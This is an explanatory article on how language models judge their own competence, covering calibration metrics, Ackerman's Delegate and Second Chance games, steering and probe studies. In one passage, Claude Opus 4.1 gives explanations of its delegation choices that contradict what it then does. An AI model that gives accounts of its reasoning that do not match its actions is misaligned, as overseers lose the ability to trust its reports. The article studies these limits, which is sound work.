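# How well language models judge their own competence: weak, task-dependent signals and ratings of effort, ability and confidence

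## What does it mean for a language model to know its own competence?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It answers nearly every question it is given, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. People who rely on the answers would like to tell which are right without checking each one. The model itself may provide that information through a probability it computes while answering, a rating it gives when asked, the pattern of its internal activity, or a decision to hand the question to someone else. A self-signal is a quantity of this kind, which comes from the model and carries information about whether its own answer is or will be right.

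A language model knows its own competence to the extent that some signal it produces about itself tracks its success. In a fuller sense, knowing its competence also depends on how sensibly the model uses that signal. Neither sense implies that the model feels sure or unsure of anything.

### Monitoring, control and the opt-out test

Judging one's own competence is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, a term the psychologist John Flavell introduced in the 1970s. Metacognition covers monitoring, which is estimating how well one is doing, and control, which is changing what one does because of that estimate. A student who notices that they have not understood a chapter is monitoring, and if they reread it for that reason, they are using control.

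Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, defined monitoring and control precisely. They split thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level up to the meta-level, and in control it flows back down. They compared this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. A system can have monitoring without control, with good information about itself but no means of acting on it.

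Nelson and Narens also wanted psychologists to treat people's reports on their own minds as behaviour to compare with the facts, much as a student of optics tests a telescope for distortion instead of trusting what it shows. In one of their own studies, college students studied a list at their own pace and were told to stay on each item until they were sure of recalling it. They stopped far too soon, and later recalled 49% of the items. Their monitoring was still of some use, since related work found that people spent longer on the items they expected to be hard.

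Animals cannot give reports, so researchers had to look at their choices. The most common design is the opt-out test. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* describes it as letting the animal decline a difficult task with a good reward and take an easier task or a fixed, smaller reward. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* recounts an early version in which rhesus macaques saw an image and later chose whether to take a memory test on it. They were right more often on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not refuse. If they had declined at random, the two rates would have been the same.

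That result is suggestive, but a monkey might decline without consulting its memory, because it has learned that it does badly on some kinds of picture. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, reviewed two decades of such work and concluded that great apes and some macaques do monitor and control some of their thinking. They also held that no single test design rules out other explanations, and recommended using several with different weaknesses. Similarly, a language model might look self-aware by declining every long, technical question, while using only information available to anyone who reads the question. Whether a model's signals work is a separate question from whether it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that such an outsider lacks.

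The word "metacognition" has become loose in writing about language models. In a survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that there is no agreed definition and that many papers use the term for any routine in which a model reviews and revises its output. Monitoring and control in the older sense are narrower and easier to test.

### Before the answer and after it

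Psychologists separate prospective judgements, about how well one will do, from retrospective ones, about how well one has just done. Subias and colleagues note that the two seem to rely on different mechanisms. Nelson and Narens found only weak correlations even among three prospective judgements: how easy an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one would recognise an answer one cannot now recall.

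*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the usual starting point for research on this question in language models, tested both kinds of judgement on Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. In one procedure, the model answered a question and was then given its own answer with the options "True" and "False". The probability it assigned to "True" was its judgement, P(True). In the other, the model was trained to predict from the question alone the probability that it would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". Both signals were useful for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and larger models generally did better, but the forecasts generalised imperfectly to kinds of task absent from their training.

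A model has more information when it judges an answer after giving it than when it makes a forecast beforehand, because it can inspect the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that these later judgements improved further when the model also saw several other answers it had produced to the same question, at least when the answers were short. But judging an answer is partly a different task from forecasting. Whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States is a question about the world, and a model has no explicit way of telling that it wrote the answer itself, whereas a forecast is about whether that particular model will answer correctly.

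Even this forecast is an imperfect measure of whether a model knows its own competence. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the target. A model that picked integers at random when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four, and would seem to "know" the answer to that degree. They also noted that the forecast might learn how hard questions are in general. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Model A's average forecast was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only model B answered correctly. B showed a similar gap in the other direction. This suggests that a small part of the forecasts was specific to each model.

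A forecast is useful for deciding whether to attempt a task or send it elsewhere, which matters when the attempt would take a lot of resources. Once the task has been attempted, a judgement can only help in deciding what to do with the work already done.

### Four places to look for a signal

**Token probabilities.** At each step, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks is a signal of its competence that requires no extra computation. The signal is harder to interpret in free text, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. It can also be weak. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Among those that return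 probabilities, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one between 50% and 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. A model also can't use these probabilities while it is computing what to write, because they come out of its last layer. At best, it can use something earlier in the computation that is correlated with them.

**Stated ratings.** Researchers can ask a model to rate itself. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models answer and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort and ability. Asking works with any model that produces words, even if its makers keep the probabilities hidden. The drawback, which Ackerman stresses, is that models learn to produce plausible replies from human writing, and people often write about how sure they are. A model's convincing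 statement of doubt may come from those descriptions. P(True) combines the two methods by asking the question in words and reading the reply as a probability.

**Internal activations.** To get from a question to an answer, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A researcher with access to them can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model will succeed. If the probe works, the activations contain information about success, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. P(IK) is a similar method that adds an extra output to the model, but its training changed the whole model as well as the new output. It therefore measures what a model can learn to predict, which may be more than it could predict before that training.

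**Choices.** The opt-out test can be used on language models almost unchanged. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model answers each of a series of hard questions or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. Earlier rounds in the prompt show how good the teammate is. The model gives no rating. If it keeps the questions it would get right and delegates the rest, that is evidence of both monitoring and control. Failure is harder to interpret, because some models rarely delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and this reluctance may be a habit from later training that hides a good signal of their own competence.

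The four may not agree. Liu and colleagues report cases where a model contains information that predicts its success, but its behaviour does not adapt.

### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a model answers five questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. It rates its three right answers 9, 8 and 8, and its two wrong answers 8 and 6. How good are the ratings?

Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A signal with no information scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if three right answers are rated 9, 8 and 8 and two wrong ones are rated 8 and 6, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong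 answer. The right answer is rated higher in four pairs and ties in two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration concerns the level of the ratings, meaning whether stated probabilities match how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, 80% of them are right. Read as probabilities, the five ratings average 0.78, but the model's accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 0.60, so it is overconfident by 0.18. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this figure, because the 9 was slightly too low for an answer that was right. Comparing ratings with accuracy separately at each rating value and averaging the sizes of the gaps gives 0.22. Expected calibration error, a common summary, works the same way, but usually sorts answers into ten groups.

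Neither property implies the other. Subtracting three points from every rating would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but change the model from overconfident to underconfident. If the model instead rated every answer 6, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 60% of the time, but the ratings would be useless for picking out the wrong answers.

### The Brier score and its three parts

A single score that responds to both properties is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

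$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

The squared distances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 for the three right answers and 0.64 and 0.36 for the two wrong ones. The average of all five is 0.218, and lower is better.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to take the score apart. Sort the answers into groups, so that all answers in group $g$ have the same rating $p_g$. Let $s_g$ be that group's share of all the answers, $a_g$ the fraction of the group that is right, and $\bar{a}$ the accuracy overall. Then:

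$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g s_g(p_g - a_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g s_g(a_g - \bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) breaks down the average squared distance between ratings and outcomes in two steps. Within a group with rating $p_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, this average is $(p_g - a_g)^2 + a_g(1-a_g)$, where the first term is the squared gap between rating and accuracy and the second is a remainder that no single rating for the group could remove. Averaged over the groups, the remainder equals $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$, where $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the groups' accuracies.

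The first term is calibration error, which meteorologists confusingly call "reliability" even though a high value is bad. The second is resolution, which measures how far the ratings sort answers into groups that differ in accuracy. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right and is largest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time. For the five answers, the calibration error is 0.085, the resolution 0.107 and the uncertainty 0.24, which again gives 0.218.

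Uncertainty is also the score of a forecaster who always states the average, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, so a set of ratings beats that forecaster only when its resolution exceeds its calibration error. Here it does, narrowly. Because uncertainty differs between tasks, comparing Brier scores across tasks can mislead. The smallest models that Kadavath and colleagues tested got good Brier scores when judging their own computer code, because nearly all of the code was wrong and a low probability was an easy guess.

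Resolution resembles discrimination but ignores the direction of the forecasts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who assigns probability 0 to everything that happens and 1 to everything that does not. Resolution is then as high as it can be, because the forecasts separate the cases perfectly, but the AUROC is 0. Direction also matters for effort ratings, because researchers read a high rating as a sign of likely failure and have to reverse the scale before computing an AUROC.

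Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. The forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert note that one can always correct calibration statistically, given a record of past forecasts and outcomes, but that no such correction improves resolution. Kadavath and colleagues found that models with further training on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment of temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, largely fixed this on three different tests.

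Their forecasts made before answering show that, on real tasks, a model can have one of the two properties without the other. A 52-billion-parameter model whose forecasting was trained only on trivia questions ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score there was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of one half would get. On a story-completion task, its Brier score was 0.431, worse than that constant forecast's, because it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its AUROC on that task was 0.606, which suggests that recalibration alone would not have fixed its forecasts. Training on four kinds of task, including story completion, raised that AUROC to 0.853.

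### How pooling misleads

An AUROC depends on which answers are compared. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 items on an easy task and 10 of 100 on a hard one, and it rates every item on the easy task 9 and every item on the hard task 1.

Within either task the ratings are worthless. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Now pool the 200 items. There are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, hence 10,000 pairs:

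| | Wrong, easy task (10) | Wrong, hard task (90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right, easy task (90)** | 900 ties | 8,100 wins |
| **Right, hard task (10)** | 100 losses | 900 ties |

The wins and half the ties come to 9,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90, which is excellent by the usual standards. Yet within any single task, the signal does not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. It only reflects which task the model is doing, so a list of past success rates, one per task, would work equally well.

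Decomposing the Brier score misleads in the same way. If we read the ratings as 0.9 and 0.1, the Brier score is 0.09 both within each task and over the pool. Within each task, the whole score is uncertainty and the resolution is zero. In the pool, uncertainty rises to 0.25 and resolution to 0.16, although the ratings are unchanged.

Pooling can also hide a good signal. Suppose the model rates its right answers 5 and its wrong answers 4 on the easy task, and its right answers 9 and its wrong answers 8 on the hard task. The ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly within each task, yet the pooled AUROC is 0.19, because the many wrong answers on the hard task are rated higher than the many right answers on the easy one.

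Within-task discrimination is telling right answers from wrong ones within a single task, and between-task discrimination is telling easy tasks from hard ones. One can measure within-task discrimination by computing AUROC separately for each task and averaging the results, or by counting only pairs of items from the same task. The later sections rely on this distinction because a pooled figure alone cannot show how much of each it contains.

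Between-task discrimination has some value. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deliberately test how well ratings predict success when nothing is known in advance about the task, arguing that a general-purpose assistant receives all sorts of requests in one session. A service that routes such a mixture benefits from knowing that the model does badly at chess problems and well at proverbs. But a user who brings only chess problems needs to know which solutions to trust, and only the within-task figure is relevant to that.

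## Do models act on their own uncertainty when nobody asks them to report it?

Most of the models Ackerman tested act on their own uncertainty without being asked to report it, but the effect is small. He gave 17 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, two games in which they could score better by using information about themselves, but not by describing it. In the Delegate Game, a model answers a question or leaves it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, it has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see. Ackerman analysed each set of questions separately, so a model could not look self-aware just by telling an easy set from a hard one.

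The games don't use self-reports because a model's rating may only imitate how people write about being sure. There is some evidence for this worry. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. These ratings mostly followed the visible features of the questions more closely than decisions in the Delegate Game did, and followed the models' uncertainty when answering less closely.

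### How the Delegate Game works

The model first takes an ordinary test, with no teammate and no option to pass. This baseline shows which questions it gets right. Some models also return a probability for each answer option, which shows how uncertain they are.

The game prompt then opens with a record of 50 other questions from the same set. The record includes the model's own answers, without marking them right or wrong, and shows whether the teammate got each question right, but not what the teammate answered. Ackerman simulated the teammate and set its accuracy. After the record comes a new question, which the model either answers or passes to the teammate by outputting "T". Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

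Suppose the model and the teammate would each get half the questions right and don't tend to fail on the same ones. If the model delegates at random, the team also gets half right. If the model keeps exactly the questions it would get right, the team gets all of those and half of the rest, or 75%. When the two differ in ability, careless delegation can lower the team's score. A model that is right 40% of the time, with a teammate that is right 60% of the time, scores 50% by delegating half the questions at random, which is worse than delegating everything. With perfect choices it would score 76%. A demanding test of the whole skill is therefore whether the team beats its better member.

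### Facts, reasoning and the form of the question

Ackerman started with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and SimpleQA, a set of short-answer questions about often obscure facts. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an early report on the project, found that several models delegated well on GPQA but almost none did on SimpleQA. This was odd because people seem to sense at once whether they know a fact, but may have to work on a science problem before they can tell whether they can solve it.

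The two sets differ in the kind of knowledge they test and the form of the answer, so Ackerman made a second version of each. He removed the options from GPQA to get a short-answer set, GPSA, and had Claude Opus 4 write wrong options for SimpleQA to get a multiple-choice set, SimpleMC. The study used all 447 GPQA questions that passed a quality check and 500 from SimpleQA. Each model's average baseline accuracy was between 30% and 75% on multiple choice and between 9% and 42% on short answers, so there were both right and wrong answers to compare.

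A second interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, explained most of the puzzle. It first tested whether a model was more accurate on the questions it kept than on the whole set at baseline. Eight of 11 models passed on GPQA and two on SimpleQA. But a model can fail that test for reasons unrelated to self-assessment. Some models delegated too much or too little on SimpleQA, and some gave wrong answers in the game to questions they had answered correctly at baseline. Changed answers lower accuracy more on short-answer questions, because a guess at an obscure name is almost never right, while a guess on a multiple-choice question is right about a quarter of the time. Results on the two sets were much more similar when the report measured the correlation between a model's decision to keep or delegate a question and whether its baseline answer was right.

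In the final paper, Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between multiple-choice and short-answer questions (P = 0.08). Models therefore showed no sign of the advantage for facts that people seem to have, although that human advantage is an assumption here because no people played the game.

### Taking out what anyone could see

A model could delegate sensibly just by handing over whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features of each question that an outsider could use. For GPQA these included the scientific field and a human rating of difficulty, and for SimpleQA the topic and the type of answer, such as a number or a person. He also included the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that return probabilities, he added the model's own estimate of the percentage of college-educated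 people who would get the question right.

He then computed partial correlations between the model's decision to answer and its success on the same question at baseline. These measure how closely the two go together after removing whatever a list of other factors can explain, with 0 meaning no remaining relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The highest value any model reached on the four sets was about 0.3. If this were an ordinary correlation, a model that is right half the time and keeps half the questions would keep 65% of those it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong. Many models had values reliably above zero on some sets, but few did on all four. Newer and more capable models generally did better, and the trend was significant on every set except SimpleMC.

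However, correctness is a harsh standard, because a model can follow its internal signal and still score badly if the signal is poor. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75, which suggests that the signal was often poor. Lucky guesses add more noise, because a model that guesses correctly on a four-option question is counted as having known the answer.

Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the answer options, in place of correctness. For most of the models that return probabilities, entropy was significantly related to the model's decisions on both multiple-choice sets, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. The models had no direct access to these probabilities while deciding, so the result suggests that something earlier in the computation is related to both the probabilities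 and the decision. Models in thinking mode, which write out reasoning before they answer, did worse on this measure. Their final probabilities were nearly always concentrated on one option, which left little variation in entropy to correlate with their decisions.

A later training experiment may explain why entropy predicts delegation better than correctness does. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models (models whose internal numbers are public) to predict their own accuracy before answering. On topics far from the training questions, the predictions mostly tracked how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were, a rescaled measure that rises as entropy falls. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, judged medical questions on unfamiliar topics, its predictions correlated 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy.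 A model that reliably picks the same wrong answer has high concentration but low accuracy. If untrained models use a similar signal in the Delegate Game, they will answer such questions themselves instead of delegating them, and their decisions will fit entropy better than correctness. This is only an analogy, since nobody trained Ackerman's models for the game in this way.

### Why did almost no team beat its better member?

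Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better partner, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team scored well below its better member, so the model would have done better to answer every question itself or delegate them all. A correlation of 0.3 or even 0.5 was evidently not enough to prevent this. Ackerman offers several explanations, which may all be partly right.

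One is the reluctance to delegate that some models showed even with a perfect teammate. They were not simply ignoring the teammate's record, since nearly all models delegated more when the teammate was better. To measure the bias, Ackerman scored each model as

$$\text{bias} = K\,t - D\,(1-t)$$

where $t$ is the teammate's accuracy, $K$ is the rate at which the model kept questions it had got wrong at baseline, and $D$ is the rate at which it delegated questions it had got right. A positive score means too much answering. The weights make it a worse mistake to hold on to a question when the teammate is strong, and a worse mistake to give one away when the teammate is weak. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering in 15 of 16 tests, and GPT-5 was the most extreme. Grok 3 leaned the other way. It once handed over a question after noting that the teammate had got 5 of 50 right,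 and gave as its reason that the teammate might happen to know this one.

Models of similar ability from different companies had different biases, so Ackerman suspects the biases come from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. This is plausible, but the study did not compare versions of one model before and after post-training. In the second interim report, the same models were also over- or underconfident in a version with no teammate, where they could pass, so *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* concludes that the bias does not come from misjudging the partner.

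Another explanation is that the signal shifts with context. When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given to the same questions at baseline. A decision that suited the model's state during the game could therefore look like a mistake when compared with its state at baseline. If this were the full explanation, self-assessment should look much better when only stable answers are analyzed. Ackerman removed the changed answers for a related purpose, to test whether they explained the advantage of newer models. The advantage shrank but did not disappear.

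The third explanation is that models rely on misleading cues. Ackerman used regressions to estimate how much each feature of a question contributes to the decision to delegate. For nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more of the questions with that feature even though they got more of them right. Several models, for example, tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, on which they had done better than average. In many cases, the visible cues together were at least as strongly related to the decision as correctness or entropy was.

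A model's explanation may have little to do with its choice, as Claude Opus 4.1 shows. When the prompt did not insist on a one-letter reply, the model often explained its choice. It tracked the teammate's score of 40% fairly well. It received no marks for its own answers, yet it put its own score at 22% when it was about to delegate and 64% when it was about to answer. In one case it wrote that it had no confident knowledge of a question about a video game and rated itself and the teammate as equal, but still answered the question itself. Ackerman takes such inconsistency as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the model. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because a model might use a signal but explain its choice badly, but it supports his decision not to rely on what models report.

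### Is the model only sorting hard questions from easy ones?

A reader on LessWrong, the online forum where the first interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, appeared, asked whether a model could get these results just by delegating harder questions, without clearly modeling itself or its teammate. Ackerman replied that he had included a teammate to address this concern. The teammate's record gives the model other evidence of how hard the questions are, which may conflict with what it learned in training. He added that human difficulty ratings sometimes predicted delegation on GPQA, but the model's own past performance and entropy predicted it better.

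A comparison with a simpler game supports the first part of the reply. In the Pass Game there is no teammate, and a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and may pass. The models' estimates of how many people would know the answer predicted their decisions better in this game than in the Delegate Game, with an AUROC 0.07 higher. Ackerman also found that decisions were slightly less related to entropy in the Pass Game, though that difference could be chance (P = 0.057). So models rely less on general difficulty when they have a teammate, but they still use it.

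The second part is less convincing. Questions that are hard for people are not always hard for language models, so even after controlling for human difficulty, a model could still be estimating what is hard for language models in general. Such an estimate would predict the model's own errors without any information specific to that model. Moran and Whiting (2026) argue in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that the stated confidence of 20 models on factual questions is mostly a shared estimate of this kind. The Delegate Game was designed to avoid relying on what models report, but it has no control for difficulty shared among models. Ackerman's results are good evidence that models act on something related to their uncertainty, but weaker evidence that it is privileged information about the particular model.

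The same reader was concerned that when a model chooses between four answers and "T" (delegate) in one step, the options compete for probability, so "T" may win just because no answer is strong, without the model monitoring its own uncertainty. The reader suggested asking for the decision first, and Ackerman later tested this on several models that had done well. The models first chose whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. Their decisions still generally followed baseline entropy, but less closely than before. Competition between options may therefore explain part of the original effect, although Ackerman notes that the awkward two-step format may also have confused the models.

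He adds that no control could rule out the possibility that developers may have trained a model to treat certain kinds of question as ones it does badly on. The model could then delegate those questions without consulting any internal state. He thinks this is unlikely to explain everything, because models from several companies succeeded, and they did so on obscure facts that nobody would have trained them for.

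### Does uncertainty cause the decision?

A correlation between entropy and delegation does not show that uncertainty causes a model to delegate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, addressed this with a simpler choice between answering and abstaining. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions, first with four options and then with a fifth that let it decline. It declined 56.6% of the time. The probability it had given its answer in the first round predicted these refusals about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders, which controls for difficulty better than human ratings do.

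To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was deciding. Pushing the activity towards a pattern typical of low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it the other way reduced this to 7.0%. This is stronger evidence of control than the Delegate Game provides. However, they found the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was slight. The pattern may therefore reflect a tendency to abstain as well as confidence, and changing that tendency would itself change how often the model abstains.

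The prompt also urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them had one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% when it could abstain, even though it skipped more than half the questions. On a separate set of questions, its probabilities had separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so a plain cutoff on those probabilities would probably have given much higher accuracy. As in the Delegate Game, decisions about whether to answer followed the model's confidence but used it poorly.

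Reasoning models can also act on uncertainty by thinking for longer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy and with the length of their reasoning. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, whether the model gave its rating before or after solving the problem. But no model consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low, and several open-weight models reasoned for longer when they were more confident.

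A model's decisions can also respond strongly to expressions of doubt that have nothing to do with its competence. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) gave reasoning models a question and a search or retrieval tool, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of their reasoning. The models then continued, and either answered or called the tool. Across nine open-weight models and two tasks, the rate of tool calls was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

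If the models had weighed the inserted sentence against good information about their own ability, they would have followed doubt mainly on questions they could not answer alone. But a median of 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability, only 2 points better than changing decisions at random. A model can therefore be very willing to act on apparent uncertainty and still seek help on the wrong questions. The test is hard, though, since the decisions that one sentence can reverse are probably the close ones, where the model has the least information to go on. The result also does not show how accurate a model's own doubts are, because Saxena and Upadhyay supplied the doubt themselves.

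### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict what it will answer, an ability he calls self-modelling. This is different from predicting whether it will get a question right. A person, for example, may be sure they know a name but be unable to bring it to mind.

The prompt contains a question from the baseline test, a statement that the model's earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and a request for a different answer. It doesn't include the earlier answer, so to succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then choose something else.

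Models sometimes change an answer merely because the prompt is different, so the raw rate of change means little. For comparison, Ackerman ran a neutral version that told the model its response had been lost in transmission and asked it to choose again. He scored each model by how far the real game raised the rate of change above the neutral rate, as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{game rate} - \text{neutral rate}}{100\% - \text{neutral rate}}$$

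A model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 60% in the game scores 0.5. A model that can always identify and avoid its earlier answer scores 1.

Many models scored above zero, newer and larger ones more often. But a model could change its answers more often without predicting them, and Ackerman considered three ways it might do so:

- **It could choose at random.** On questions it got wrong at baseline, its new answers would then be right no more often than chance. Nearly all models did better than that, including every model with a raised rate of change.
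- **It could choose an option it finds implausible.** It would then avoid its second favourite from the baseline test. Most models instead chose their second favourite more often than chance. In the four models that *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* examined, this happened in 43.5% to 73.1% of changes, where picking evenly among the three remaining options would give 33%.
- **It could make its choice noisier.** Its probabilities would then be more spread out in the game than at baseline, so its entropy would rise. This did happen in several models.

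The last two tests need probabilities, so the full comparison covers 12 models on the multiple-choice sets, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | Passed every test | Passed every test |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, non-thinking | Passed every test | No rise in changes |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash non-thinking | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
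| Gemini 2 Flash | No rise in changes | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, thinking | Second favourite not above chance | Second favourite not above chance |
| DeepSeek Chat | No rise in changes | Second favourite not above chance |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No rise in changes | No rise in changes |

Only the three OpenAI models passed everything on both sets. Higher entropy in the others may reflect confusion at being told that an unseen answer was wrong, rather than a lack of self-modelling. Most of the models whose entropy rose in the game showed no rise under the neutral prompt, which differs by only a few words. Ackerman suggests that they may be adding variety on purpose to make up for being unable to predict themselves, but confusion would explain the data just as well.

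Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Uncertainty about the earlier answer doesn't explain this, because choosing at random among the four options would change the answer 75% of the time, and every model was far below that rate. As in the Delegate Game, there was no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.09) or between answer formats (P = 0.26).

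Models also changed their answers more often when their baseline answer had been uncertain. A person rehearsing an answer and then avoiding it should show the opposite pattern, since an answer is easiest to avoid when it is certain and comes out the same each time. A simpler mechanism would produce the models' pattern. If telling a model that its answer was wrong weakens whichever answer is currently leading, the runner-up will overtake it only when the two were already close. The model's computation would still have to respond to its own leading answer before any output, which is part of what Ackerman means by self-modelling, but this is much less than simulating its own behaviour.

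Models that did well in one game did not necessarily do well in the other. OpenAI's models did best in the Second Chance Game, but most of them were too reluctant to delegate. When Grok 3 passed a short-answer question to its teammate, it sometimes mentioned the answer it would have given, and on factual questions this often matched its baseline answer. But in the Second Chance Game, where it had to identify its baseline answer to avoid repeating it, Ackerman found no increase in how often it changed its answer on the same short-answer sets.

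## Can a model's coming success be read from its internal activity?

A model's success can often be predicted from its internal activity, though not very accurately. Before the model has written anything, a simple classifier can use its activations to predict fairly well whether it will answer a factual question correctly. Classifiers trained on factual questions do poorly on mathematics, and predictions may get worse as models reason for longer. Researchers with access to the activations can look for this signal directly. Behavioural games give only indirect evidence of it, because a model may have a good signal and still make poor decisions.

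### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes a score from a model's activations at one layer for one token. It multiplies each of these thousands of numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training a probe means finding weights that give high scores to questions the model will get right and low scores to the rest.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest ways to find the weights. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and marked the answers. Next they averaged the activations over the questions it got right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and over those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The weights are the difference between the two averages, $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$. A new question with activations $h$ gets the score

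$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (3, 1) on questions it got right and (1, 1) on questions it got wrong. Then $w$ is (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side of the midpoint.

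A more flexible classifier might predict success better, but it could also do computations that the model never does. If a weighted sum is enough to predict success, the information is in a form that the model's later layers could easily use.

### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, released between May 2024 and January 2025. They then tested the probes on other material, including GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems. They compared the probes with each model's own forecast, from 0 to 100%, of its chance of answering correctly. They also compared them with a classifier, likewise trained on trivia, whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate model.

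The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models, with the range in brackets.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.57 (0.50–0.64) | 0.81 (0.76–0.85) |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.58 (0.50–0.64) | 0.66 (0.58–0.72) |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.63 (0.50–0.76) | 0.68 (0.66–0.71) |
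| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.55 (0.50–0.67) | 0.61 (0.57–0.64) |
| Simple sums | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.61 (0.50–0.91) | 0.44 (0.34–0.53) |
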